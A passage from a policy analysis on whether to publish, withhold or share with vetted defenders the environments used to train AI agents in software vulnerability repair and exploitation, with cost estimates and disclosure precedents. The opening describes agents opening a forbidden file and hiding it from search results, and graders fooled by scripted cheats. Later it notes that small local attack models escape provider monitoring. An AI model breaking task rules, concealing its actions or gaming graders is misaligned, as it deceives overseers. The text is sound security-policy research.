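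Most graders would have missed that the agents opened the forbidden file. The agents usually did so by searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, often as a careful final check. Some removed the file from the search results, but only after the search had read it. Ten of the 11 attempts appear to have broken no other rule, so a grader that checks only whether the new key is in place and the old one is cancelled would have given them full marks. Reinforcement learning would then have made the forbidden search more likely.

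Ghosh's grader catches the search because it uses records that the agent can't edit, such as the operating system's log of opened files. Adding a paragraph that repeated the ban and named the search to the instructions reduced violations from 11 in 24 to none in 24. Ghosh did not train a model on either version, so the study shows which behaviour a weak grader would reward but doesn't measure how far the habit would spread.

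Before release, each grader also had to give a 1 to every honest solution and a 0 to every scripted cheat. There were 40 cheats in all. One printed a fake test summary. Another stored the new key backwards in a script, and an earlier version of the grader accepted it. Trial runs and a hostile review exposed the holes, which supports careful checking more than openness itself. But the cheats are now public, so other builders can try them on their own graders. Ghosh warns that a model trained against these graders may still find new holes.

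The last argument for publishing is that laboratories train on what is easy to get. Xiaomi also took coding tasks from several public collections and bought others. If good repair tasks were as plentiful as crash inputs, laboratories would probably train more on repair. A builder who publishes 1,000 well-graded repair tasks might influence several companies' models, including those of companies that would never have asked for access.

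### The case against

The same argument counts against publication when the plentiful material teaches attack. Xiaomi chose to train agents to trigger flaws partly because a service for maintainers had produced so many examples of triggering them. There are far fewer examples of the harder parts of repair, such as proving that a patch blocks every variant of an attack. Defensive work can help attackers because its most reusable by-product is an input that crashes the program.

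Attackers can download everything that defenders can. But Xiaomi also published its large model, which already scores 94.0 on CyberGym. An attacker who wants help triggering flaws can start with that model and has little reason to train the small one. The tasks are most useful to attackers who want to build a specialised model and have the staff and hardware to do it.

Rival laboratories benefit more obviously. They have the hardware, and a public collection saves them work even if they could have built it themselves. Xiaomi saved work this way by using Google's bug reports and the CyberGym team's analysis, and then improved Alibaba's model. Xiaomi's competitors can now do the same with its tasks. When a builder publishes a collection to help defenders, much of the early use will probably come from companies that sell general-purpose models.

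These companies may not be trying to improve security. Xiaomi presents its security tasks as one part of a programme for building general agents and, eventually, models that improve themselves. Finding the right input for a complicated program takes patience, debugging and close reading of code, which are all useful in other work. An environment built for safety could therefore plausibly speed up mainly general AI progress. Xiaomi's results don't settle whether this happens, because the company trained the small model separately on each subject and did not report how the security version performed on other work.

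A builder also cannot take a release back. Deleting the original files does not remove copies, and a laboratory cannot easily remove a skill from a model it has already trained. Ghosh places a unique marker in each task and asks laboratories to keep the tasks out of their training data. A cooperative laboratory can search for the marker, but someone who wants to train on the tasks can delete it in seconds.

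### When disclosure favours defenders

Peter Swire, a US law professor, offered a way to weigh such releases in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much help to defenders | Publish, as open-source developers do | Share with selected defenders |
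| Little help to defenders | Publication makes little difference to security | Keep secret, as armies do |

mruby's unit tests fit the left-hand column. A trigger for an unfixed flaw belongs at the top right, because the maintainers need it and an attacker would love to have it. A finished exploit belongs at the bottom right if the maintainers can repair the flaw without it.

Swire also explained why secrecy usually protects computers less well than it protects armies. A pit hidden under leaves may stop the first attacker, but it works less well if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Attackers can do this easily with software, since they can test their own copy of a program as often as they like. This supports publishing OSS-Fuzz records after a fix, because a determined attacker could find many of the old flaws anyway.

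Swire's model fits a training environment less well. The hidden pit protects one place, and its secret is a single fact. An environment teaches an AI model a skill it can apply to programs outside the collection. Even if all 1,000 flaws in a training set were fixed on every computer, an AI model trained on them might still find a new one. So a builder can use the age of the flaws to judge only how dangerous the individual inputs are.

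Shevlane and Dafoe come closer to this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on publishing AI research. They argue that publication is more likely to reduce misuse if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or would struggle to apply it. Defenders must also be able to understand the research and turn it into a solution, and an effective solution must exist and be cheap enough to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure customs of computer security, because software flaws are often unusually easy to fix.

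The OSS-Fuzz records largely meet these conditions. Attackers can run fuzzers too, and maintainers know how to use a crashing input. A fix usually exists by the time the record becomes public, and users can install it with an update. Many users update late, and publication exposes some of them, but the overall case for publishing the records is strong.

Xiaomi's tasks do less well. A large laboratory could have built them without help, as Xiaomi did, but a small criminal group might not have bothered. How much this matters depends on the cost of rebuilding the tasks and of training on them, which the next section examines. A bigger problem is that few maintainers or hospitals will ever train a model, so most defenders benefit only if a laboratory or vendor trains one and offers it to them at a price they can afford. Attackers also depend on others for models, but one capable group can attack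 thousands of organisations.

A tool that finds flaws faster helps defenders only if someone has time to fix them, and repair is the weakest step. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities that came to light while they built and ran a test of attacking agents on 13 Android apps. They reported all 23 to the maintainers, who had confirmed 12 and patched seven by the time of publication. They also cite figures from companies that run bug-reporting programmes, where the number of reports had more than doubled since early 2026.

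Under these conditions, publishing a good repair environment is easier to justify than publishing a good reproduction environment, even when both use the same flaws, because the repair version trains the skill that is in short supply. A laboratory that uses the package as supplied will train repair, but anyone can reverse the reward with a few lines of code, which reduces this advantage.

### Publishing everything except the attacks

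Builders can publish part of an environment and withhold the rest. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues released the 13 Android apps, the software that runs the test and 495 graders, which they call probes. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs because these would give attackers a working exploit against the tested versions. They also withheld most of the paired vulnerable and repaired versions that show which flaw an exploit used. They released the pairs for five flaws that were already public and had runnable tasks, and will add the others as the fixes ship.

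A probe checks a rule that an app should always obey, without describing how the rule might be broken. Home Assistant, for example, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so only the official app should be able to report where the phone is. The probe records the location before an attack and checks afterwards whether it has changed. One agent found that the official app accepted location messages from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could falsely report that the owner had come home. The probe caught this attack even though the flaw was unknown at the time.

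Maintainers who receive too many reports can run each submitted exploit against the probes and look first at the ones that break an important rule. Writing and checking the probes took about 30 hours per app, which is a lot for a volunteer. Publishing them saves the 13 projects that work and gives others an example to copy.

But a probe can also grade attacks, and it doesn't have to be reversed first, as a repair grader does. A developer can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever a probe detects a broken rule. The published tests included 500 runs, with two attempts at each combination of agent, app and conditions. Agents triggered at least one probe in 124 of them, or about 25 percent, well above the 2 or 3 percent pass rate that Barber and Denain heard a training task needs. The collection would still make a narrow training set, because it covers only 13 apps and the agents triggered only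 34 different probes.

Attackers may also get some hints from the list of probes. Zhang and colleagues chose the rules partly by studying early runs of attacking agents. They wrote each probe without reference to a particular exploit, which limits what it reveals, but a probe still shows which actions they thought worth checking. Heldt and colleagues were more cautious about unfixed flaws and hid even the names of the weakness types.

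Zhang and colleagues follow two earlier benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, in choosing to publish at all. Andy Zhang is the lead author of both, so this is one research group's consistent policy more than independent support for publishing. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is built around 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for.

The 2025 BountyBench paper summarises the shared reasons for release. Defenders can use attacking agents to test their own systems. Other groups had already released similar work, so one more release would add little risk. Regulators need evidence of what agents can do, and other researchers need to be able to repeat the experiments. The paper adds that BountyBench also measures patching, which favours defenders. This reason did not apply to Cybench.

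The argument that publishing an environment adds little risk has weakened more over time than the other arguments. In Cybench's first tests, in 2024, the best agents solved only tasks that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less. But the agents in the Android study found new flaws in apps with millions of downloads. Another problem with the argument is that each release makes the next one look less important. Ten small additions could together make a large difference, even though each builder could truthfully describe its own as minor.

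*ExploitGym* bases its justification more on its contents. Its tasks come from public sources, and developers had fixed every flaw before the team included it. The team also argues that writing exploits has long helped defenders judge how serious a flaw is and whether a protection works. It concedes that the same skill makes attacks easier, and leaves wider safeguards to a broader discussion.

*ExploitGym* also lacks reference solutions for some tasks, mainly because working exploits are so hard to write. A useful side effect is that a model cannot memorise solutions to those tasks. But each task still includes an input that triggers the vulnerability and a way to check success, which is enough for reinforcement learning if the model succeeds often enough.

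The paper describes the benchmark as strictly for research and evaluation, but does not restrict who can have it. According to kenhuangus, a technology newsletter, the code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. By contrast, OpenCyberRange, which publishes a benchmark called PostExploitBench, reviews each access request by hand and requires users to agree not to train or improve a model with any of the files. Those terms address the skill a model might gain, while the precautions in *ExploitGym* and the Android study mostly protect users of particular programs.

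The Android exploits may not stay secret for long. Each agent had two hours per run, and OpenCode with GPT-5.6-Sol alone exploited 14 of the 19 known flaws that at least one agent found. All five agents found four of those 19. Someone who downloads the apps and probes could use a similar agent to recover many of the missing exploits, so withholding them mainly means that others must spend time and money to produce them again.

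## What it costs an outsider to rebuild a withheld environment

Withholding an environment protects nobody if an attacker can make or buy an equivalent with little money, time or skill. For repair tasks based on public flaws, the price has fallen to a few dollars or less per task. Some other kinds of material are still hard to reproduce at any price.

### What a task costs when people make it

Most people Barber and Denain asked about prices put an ordinary task at $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. Two founders of environment companies said independently that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. This premium may only compensate the supplier for not selling the same task to other laboratories. An exclusive sale doesn't stop a competitor from ordering a similar task from another supplier.

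The prices are consistent with published figures for the labor involved. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experts who spent 5 to 24 hours turning one public vulnerability into a working task, or $500 to $2,400 at an assumed $100 an hour. In an older study, described in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory flaws, or about 10 hours per flaw. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study succeeded with only 54.9 percent of the flaws, which would raise the figure to about 18 hours per success.

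### Rebuilding public flaws automatically

Ullah and colleagues used a group of AI agents, called CVE-GENIE, to rebuild environments for known software flaws. It starts from an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue and collects the source code, the fix and any published advice. Some agents then install the flawed version, others produce an input that triggers the flaw, and others write a grader. Separate agents review the results and send faulty work back. CVE-GENIE rebuilt 428 of 841 flaws, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, rebuilt none when working alone.

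*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a system that automatically turns old hacking-contest puzzles into training environments. A language model determines whether each puzzle needs a running server and writes the files that set up the puzzle's container.

The 2026 systems are cheaper or more complete. Nguyen and colleagues reproduced 54.5 percent of 110 flaws without human help, at an average of $0.73 each. Their method relies on published proof-of-concept exploits, so it works best on well-documented flaws. CVE-Factory produces a complete task package in an average of 48 minutes. It succeeded on 90.3 percent of 31 flaws from CVE-GENIE's collection, compared with 48.4 percent for CVE-GENIE.

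Automatic success counts need checking, however. When Luo and colleagues ran CVE-Factory on 554 recent flaws, it marked 499 as successes, but human reviewers rejected 187 of those. The most common fault was that the agents had written a small imitation of the software instead of installing the real program. The remaining 312 tasks are 56 percent of the attempts. The team's headline rate of 66.2 percent is higher because it leaves out flaws that nobody could have rebuilt, such as those whose source code had disappeared.

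These rates also come from favourable samples. Luo and colleagues scored flaws for ease of rebuilding before choosing their 554, and gave lower scores to those that needed special hardware or proprietary software. The systems would do worse on a random selection from the public catalogue, which gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone. But an outsider who wants 1,000 tasks can also choose flaws that are easy to rebuild, and Luo and colleagues built more than 1,000 tasks for training.

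### Planting new flaws

An outsider doesn't even need a record of a real flaw to build an environment. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent introduce flaws into sound open-source programs. In one case, the agent removed a check from Guetzli, Google's image compression tool, that confirmed a file contained as much data as it declared. The original code then serves as the reference patch.

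A planted flaw counts as valid only if the damaged program still passes its unit tests and some input triggers the flaw in it but not in the original. The attack grader described earlier uses almost the same condition, but with the repaired program in place of the original. The system made 16,172 attempts to get 1,034 valid flaws in 80 projects. Including failed attempts, each valid flaw cost only $0.25 in electricity, or $0.42 at a hosted model's prices. The electricity figure applies only if the builder already owns the hardware.

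Nine of the flaws are in mruby. At the average cost per flaw, the total was less than $4, so withholding the mruby package would hardly slow down anyone who wanted to practise repairing that program.

Training on planted flaws does improve a model's ability to repair code. The team recorded a stronger model's successful repairs and trained Gemma-4-31B to imitate them, which raised its score on SEC-bench from 58.0 to 72.7 percent, close to the stronger model's 74.0 percent. Gemma-4-31B also improved slightly on real flaws in three programming languages absent from the training set. A smaller version, with 12 billion parameters, needed more data to benefit. It did worse than before training after 220 recorded repairs, but clearly better after 880. An outsider with a small sample of an environment may therefore benefit much less than the sample's share of the tasks suggests.

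It is less clear how closely planted flaws resemble real ones. The changes affect about as many functions as real patches do, but they differ more in how many files they touch. Half alter two lines or fewer. These measurements don't show whether a planted flaw is as hard to find or repair as a real one.

### The bill for 1,000 tasks

Suppose an outsider wants to replace a withheld collection of 1,000 repair tasks and train a model on it. If *N* is the number of tasks, *a* the cost of one attempt to build a task, *s* the share of attempts that succeed, *h* the cost of human checking per good task and *c* the cost of computing per task, the total is:

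C = N × (a/s + h + c)

For CVE-GENIE, a/s is $2.77 divided by 0.51, or about $5.40. This may be too high, since the published average may already include failed attempts. At CVE-Factory's rejection rate, 1,000 good tasks require about 1,600 candidates. Assuming an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each candidate, *h* is $80 per good task. For computing, Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Mechanize, a company that builds environments.

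| For 1,000 tasks | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Buying them without exclusive rights | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Buying them exclusively | $800,000 to $10 million |
| Rebuilding public flaws automatically | $1,300 to $5,400 |
| Planting new flaws automatically | $250 to $420 |
| Having an engineer check automatic results | about $80,000 |
| Reinforcement learning at a leading laboratory | about $2.4 million |

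The total cost with CVE-GENIE is about $2.5 million, and building and checking account for little more than 3 percent of it. Even if the outsider buys every task at $2,000, computing still costs more than the tasks. The tasks cost more only if the purchases are exclusive or the tasks are unusually complex.

A rival laboratory's main expense is computing, which it would pay for even if the tasks were free. Withholding the collection adds at most $2 million to its costs if it buys ordinary replacements and perhaps $85,000 if it builds them. Barber and Denain mention a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. A laboratory spending at that scale won't decide whether to train on security based on the price of 1,000 tasks, although it may prefer to avoid the delay of replacing them.

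A criminal group could plant 1,000 flaws and record a stronger model's attempts for about $1,000, which is what those two steps cost the CyberForge team. The $2,400 figure doesn't apply, because the group would not train a leading laboratory's model. Training a small model can cost little more than $100, as a later example shows. The largest cost is probably staff. One month's pay for an engineer who can run such a project would exceed all the other costs combined, and the group would have to take that engineer off work that already earns money. The published code for CVE-GENIE, CVE-Factory and CyberForge lowers the skill required, but the group would still need someone who can tell a good task from a mock-up.

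A state with a serious cyber programme can afford every item in the table. It would be more interested in material it cannot simply buy, and it may already have some of its own.

The table understates the cost of running environments. Luo and colleagues trained only by imitation because keeping thousands of live environments running for reinforcement learning was too expensive. An outsider can build a task for a few dollars and still struggle to pay for running it thousands of times.

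### What public material cannot supply

CVE-GENIE and similar systems cannot rebuild an environment around an undisclosed flaw, because they need a public record to start from. The benefit of withholding such a flaw depends on how an attacker would use it. A planted flaw may serve almost as well for training a model, but it is useless for breaking into other people's computers because it exists only in the altered copy of the software. A real flaw may be very valuable for that purpose. A builder could therefore publish repair tasks without exposing users by planting the flaws, though models would still learn skills that attackers can use.

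Stronger models are also making undisclosed flaws easier to replace. An attacker who cannot get a builder's private flaw can search for another. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Mozilla, which fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, most of them found by AI agents. A particular flaw is still irreplaceable to an attacker targeting the one program that contains it.

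Records of real intrusions are harder to replace. They show what intruders did on a working network, which warnings appeared and what the defenders missed, and victims rarely publish this in detail. A language model can write convincing logs, but nobody can check whether their mistakes, background noise and gaps are realistic without real logs to compare them with. Criminals and states know what they did in their own attacks, but they usually don't know what the victim's monitoring recorded, which is the more valuable part for training a model to triage alerts or avoid triggering them.

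Faithful copies of working networks are also expensive, even when the software is well known. Barber and Denain report about $20,000 for a simple replica of a website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. One researcher told them that many cheap replicas are too buggy to be useful. CVE-Factory had a slightly higher success rate on tasks with two containers, typically a web application and its database, than on tasks with one, but the rate fell for tasks with three or four. Models will probably get better at assembling such systems, and an outsider could then make a believable company network. To copy a specific hospital's network, the outsider would still need to know how the hospital had set it up, including forgotten accounts and undocumented exceptions.

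Stronger models seem closer to replacing expert-checked graders than any other part of an environment, but people still do much of this work. The *ExploitGym* team checked by hand that each input that triggers a flaw in an ordinary program matched the flaw's description. For some flaws in the Linux kernel, people and agents together reduced complete exploits to inputs that only trigger the flaw. Quality control was also the main obstacle to growth that suppliers described to Barber and Denain.

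CVE-GENIE shows why the checking matters. Its first grader for a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library, searched the program's output for the name of a specific error, so any program that printed that name would have passed. After an agent criticised this, the next version checked that the flawed release was installed and that the error came from the library's own code.

Luo and colleagues tried to automate the final review too. Their first AI reviewer wrongly approved 16 of 70 tasks, mainly because it accepted other agents' excuses for their shortcuts. They told the next version to ignore those excuses and gave it a detailed list of faults. It agreed with human reviewers on all 500 flaws they compared. CVE-Factory's tests can also be stricter than experts' tests. In one case, they revealed that the official fix for a JavaScript library protected Unix systems but not Windows.

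If the reviewer does as well on new collections, an outsider would save most of the $80,000 for checking. But agreement with human reviewers doesn't guarantee that a grader is sound. Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym carefully, yet Xiaomi still found faults in its grader when preparing to train on similar tasks. During reinforcement learning, a model makes thousands of attempts and may find a loophole that no reviewer considered. A grader that has held up through a large training run is therefore worth more than one that has only been reviewed, and an outsider can match it only by paying for a similar run.

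### What attackers gain from training

These sums apply only if attackers want to train a model, and a general model may already do what they need. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning methods to make the model as dangerous as it could, assuming an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than $1 million.

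For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking-contest challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. On simulated networks, which required combining several steps, it failed every time unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. More security exercises did little to correct these, perhaps because the model already had extensive training as an agent.

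This experiment is now dated. It used a small set of puzzles that included no undisclosed flaws from real software, and today's open models are far more capable. It still shows that a large budget cannot make up for a weak base model or a narrow set of tasks.

In apparent contrast, Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a Princeton study from the same period, reports that less than $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on a set of contest challenges by more than 40 percent over its starting level. The study compared five kinds of improvement, only one of which involved training the model's weights. The most promising was revising the agent's instructions after failures. The study is therefore better evidence of how cheaply an attacker can improve a harness than of the value of an environment. An attacker still needs a way to tell success from failure, but hacking often provides one without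 a purpose-built grader.

Results from small specialised models have since strengthened the case for training. Normann and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card, to perform privilege escalation, which means gaining full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account. The original model succeeded within 20 rounds of interaction in 40.8 percent of runs. Imitation raised this to 79.2 percent and reinforcement learning to 93.3 percent. Training the final model cost an estimated $121.08, not counting the alternatives the team tried.

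Normann and colleagues wrote ten generators, so they didn't need a withheld environment. Each generator produces endless variations on one kind of misconfiguration. The test used names, passwords and files that had not appeared in training, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run without special training, but each success cost about 17.6 cents, compared with 0.2 cents for the small model. At that difference, training the small model pays for itself after roughly 700 successes. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that the team had used as the teacher, succeeded in 99.2 percent of runs at about half a cent each. Compared with using that model, the training would take around 47,000 successes to pay for itself, so few attackers would train a model to save money.

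Privacy is a better reason for an attacker to use a small model. A company that hosts a model can monitor its customers and close their accounts, while a small model on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any provider. DeepSeek V4 Flash can also be downloaded, but the small model needs 8 gigabytes, while DeepSeek's weights take up about 160, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold.

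Local models give defenders privacy, and training can make them better at repairing flaws. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to their security tasks, and its score on a test of recent flaws rose from 5.3 to 35.8 percent. The same amount of training on general command-line tasks produced more than half of that gain, raising the score to 21.7 percent. An outsider could have achieved that part of the improvement even if the security tasks had been withheld.

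Specialised training can also be narrow. Normann and colleagues left one kind of weakness, container escape, out of the training set, and their model succeeded in only two of ten runs on it. A broad withheld environment could therefore help an attacker who depends on a small model, by covering weaknesses that the attacker's own generators miss. But Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, solved the same problem in all ten runs without specialised training.

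## How sharing with vetted defenders works

Even when outsiders cannot easily rebuild an environment, its custodian (whoever holds it and decides on requests for it) still has to get it to defenders in a form they can use. The more a defender can keep and change, the more useful the environment is, but the less control the custodian has afterwards.

### Four forms of restricted release

| Form | What the recipient holds afterwards | What the custodian can log or revoke | Cost in usefulness |
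| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed copy | The whole package | Logs who has it; can end the licence but not confirm deletion | Low |
| Exclusive sale | The whole package, which no one else may buy | The same, with only one holder to watch | None for the buyer, very high for other defenders |
| Access split by part | Only the approved parts | Logs each request; can refuse further parts | Depends on the missing part |
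| Hosted use | Scores or a trained model | Logs every run; can stop access at once | High for development, low for testing |

To get a licensed copy, the defender signs an agreement, then downloads the package and runs it on its own computers. OpenCyberRange shares its benchmark on similar terms. The custodian knows only what the defender reports about how it uses the package. For the defender, a licensed copy is almost as good as open publication. A security vendor with the mruby package could rewrite its harness, rerun failed attempts and read the grader's code when a score looked wrong.

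An exclusive sale leaves fewer places where the files could leak. But the seller chooses the buyer by price, and the contract shuts out every other defender, including the maintainers of the flawed software.

A custodian can split access by part, giving many defenders the code, containers and unit tests but only a few the exploits. But the environment often doesn't work without its dangerous part. With only the mruby code and its tests, a vendor could check that a patch breaks nothing but not that it fixes the flaw. The split works better when the open part is useful alone. DARPA's *CASTLE* programme, which trains agents to defend realistic networks, plans to publish datasets from its toolkit so that others can compare defences.

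In hosted use, the environment stays with the custodian. A defender that submits a finished agent for testing needs only scores in return, which is what Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues offer for their 150 private tasks. A defender that submits a model for training gets back new weights. Few laboratories would hand over the weights of their best model, so most would probably prefer to keep it and have it send commands over a network to containers the custodian runs.

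Under that arrangement, the laboratory sees everything its agent sees, so if the agent opens the mruby trigger, the laboratory has it too. The custodian can prevent this by keeping the trigger inside the grader and giving the agent only the code and a description, but then the agent has to find the flaw before it can repair it. The custodian also has to pay for the containers or charge for them. At 64 attempts per task, one pass through 1,000 tasks takes 64,000 runs.

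Researchers in other fields already work under such conditions. SOMAR, an archive of social media data, lets approved researchers use some datasets only inside its virtual workspace. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that users of high-risk AI models might have to work at secured terminals in controlled buildings.

Close logging can deter defenders, because their requests may reveal a client's network or an unfixed weakness. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes technical remedies, such as analysing encrypted data without decrypting it, and warns that AI developers might compete for customers by monitoring them less. The confidentiality problem is milder for training environments than for AI models, because the software inside the environment belongs to the custodian. A vendor therefore reveals how its agent works but not its clients' systems.

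### Microsoft's advance notice to security vendors

Since 2008, Microsoft has shared details of flaws with security vendors before releasing the fixes, through its Active Protections Program (MAPP). Van Horenbeeck (2012), in *Inside the MAPP program*, explains that attackers had learned to find the flaws Microsoft had fixed by comparing each monthly update with the previous version of the software. Antivirus vendors had to do the same to write signatures, the rules their products use to recognise an attack, and usually finished hours or days after the update. Until then, companies that were still testing the update before installing it had no protection.

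Partners received a technical description of each flaw, steps for telling a dangerous file or network message from a normal one, and a list of traces an attack might leave, such as log entries. They also got a proof-of-concept input, which is a non-malicious file that met the triggering condition. It serves as a very simple grader because a detection signature that misses it has failed. Microsoft now provides proof-of-concept code only occasionally.

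The notice period depends on how much Microsoft trusts the partner. Firms whose governments require them to report vulnerabilities get general information six hours before the update and never receive proof-of-concept code. Partners without such a duty can get 24 hours' notice. Experienced partners that share data on attacks and reliably protect their customers get five days' notice, and a small invited group helps test the guidance.

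To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell a product or service that blocks attacks on Microsoft's customers. Products that only detect attacks do not qualify. The company must write its own signatures, show that it can keep the data safe and disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. It cannot make attack tools, even for legitimate penetration testing. Membership was free in Van Horenbeeck's time.

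Microsoft also checks what partners do with the information. They must comment on it within ten days of the update and, after 30 days, report which flaws they covered and what their products observed. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that don't meet these requirements. The custodian of a training environment could ask recipients for similar reports on which models they had trained and which repairs had reached users.

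Help from engineers also matters. After Microsoft fixed a flaw in how Office read Rich Text documents, many vendors still had no good way to examine that format, so Microsoft built them a tool that picked out malicious files. A vendor with a difficult environment would need similar help, which adds to the custodian's costs.

Van Horenbeeck, who managed the programme, wrote that protection was now usually ready when the update came out. He gave no figures, so it is hard to say how many attacks this prevented. He acknowledged that the programme could not protect against flaws Microsoft didn't know about, and that some products were poorly suited to blocking certain attacks.

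The design suits information that soon loses its value. Most partners have to keep a secret for five days at most, because anyone can study the update once it is out. Even that has proved difficult. Windows Central reported that Microsoft reduced access for some Chinese companies in 2025 after investigating attacks on its customers. A training environment can remain useful for years, so its custodian would rely on the same kind of contract for far longer.

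### Permanent custody of biosecurity data

Biology offers a closer precedent for long-term custody. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, showed that open-source AI tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that this screening often missed them. They tested variants of 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, and used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to keep their function. They then worked with four DNA companies to develop software updates that caught far more of the variants likely to remain functional.

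In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the companies patched the original weakness within a week or two, but working out how to release the findings took up to two years. Some advisers wanted full disclosure, while others wanted to disclose as little as possible. When the team submitted its paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for sensitive details that the team had left out.

The team's answer was to place the withheld material with IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, described three tiers:

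| Tier | Contents | Closest equivalent in cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The rewritten protein sequences | Disguised malware |
| 2 | The sequences, with a record of which ones screening caught | Disguised malware with the detector's verdicts |
| 3 | The code that produced and tested them | The environment for training agents to evade the detector |

The team sorted the material by how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. This comparison also gave the team reasons to publish more, and the *Science* version includes a good deal that was left out of the 2024 preprint.

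Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with a confidentiality clause. Alexanian said the rules should exclude people for specific reasons and let most others in. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, and they can reply.

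Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* also describes long-term arrangements. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment from the project permanently funds storage, distribution and review. Cybersecurity benchmarks often come from university groups whose members move on after a few years, so a builder who promises to review requests needs a similar plan.

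IBBIS is only partly independent of the project, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper and the project provided the endowment, but it has less reason than a commercial laboratory to refuse a competitor. A more serious limit is that approved researchers receive the data and software themselves. The scheme therefore amounts to a licensed copy split into tiers, and IBBIS cannot easily take the material back.

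Biology has a second barrier that software lacks. Alexanian pointed out that a dangerous protein or virus can do no harm until someone makes it, which gives DNA companies a chance to refuse the order. An attacker with a working exploit doesn't need a manufacturer, so a mistake in vetting is harder to correct.

Custodians of biological AI tools are building similar systems. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, argue that controlling access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool. But review takes time. Scientists who use Biohub's *Request for Research Access* form to ask to work with restricted search terms or sequences may wait up to 30 days. That may be tolerable for a research project, but a vendor responding to a new kind of attack could not wait that long.

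### What Bugcrowd sells, and to whom

Bugcrowd, a company that organises security testing by outside researchers, offers AI developers hundreds of thousands of training environments built from flaws in open-source software (Bugcrowd, 2026). Bugcrowd says leading providers of language models already use them. The technology comes from Mayhem Security, which Bugcrowd bought. SiliconANGLE traces Mayhem's methods to a DARPA competition (*Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities*, 2026).

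Bugcrowd's *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI* describes a product that combines closely related attack and repair tasks. In an exploitation task, the agent must write a working exploit using the source code, the compiled program and a bug report. In a patching task, it starts with the vulnerable program, a working exploit and a set of tests. In other tasks, it must find one flaw or list every flaw in a program, including unknown ones. Some of these could still be present in current versions, so a careful seller would specify in the contract who has to report them to the maintainers.

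Much less is known about how Bugcrowd chooses its customers. It says the product is for model providers and advanced AI research teams, and invites them to ask for a pilot. Neither the announcement nor the sales page gives criteria for refusing a buyer or conditions on the release of a trained model. Bugcrowd may check buyers privately, and a company that deals with a few large laboratories presumably knows who they are, but the public cannot judge any such checks. Microsoft's rule excluding makers of attack tools would probably exclude Bugcrowd.

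It is also unclear whether stricter vetting would achieve much. Bugcrowd quotes an unnamed laboratory manager who says building even a few hundred environments would have taken the whole team years. Planting flaws automatically, as CyberForge does, is far cheaper. Bugcrowd's tasks use real flaws and may have much better graders, but an attacker it turned away could still get a usable substitute cheaply.

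### Matching access to risk

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes "differential access", deciding who gets an AI capability in a way that favours defenders. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches for AI models. The last column of the table below applies them to training environments.

| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access | Likely form for an environment |
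| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promote access | Lower risk | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Open publication with technical support |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Vetted defenders, at different levels | Licensed copy or access split by part |
| Deny by default | Highest risk | A select few | Hosted use |

A developer chooses between them by testing the model's cyber skills on a seven-level scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer uses the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

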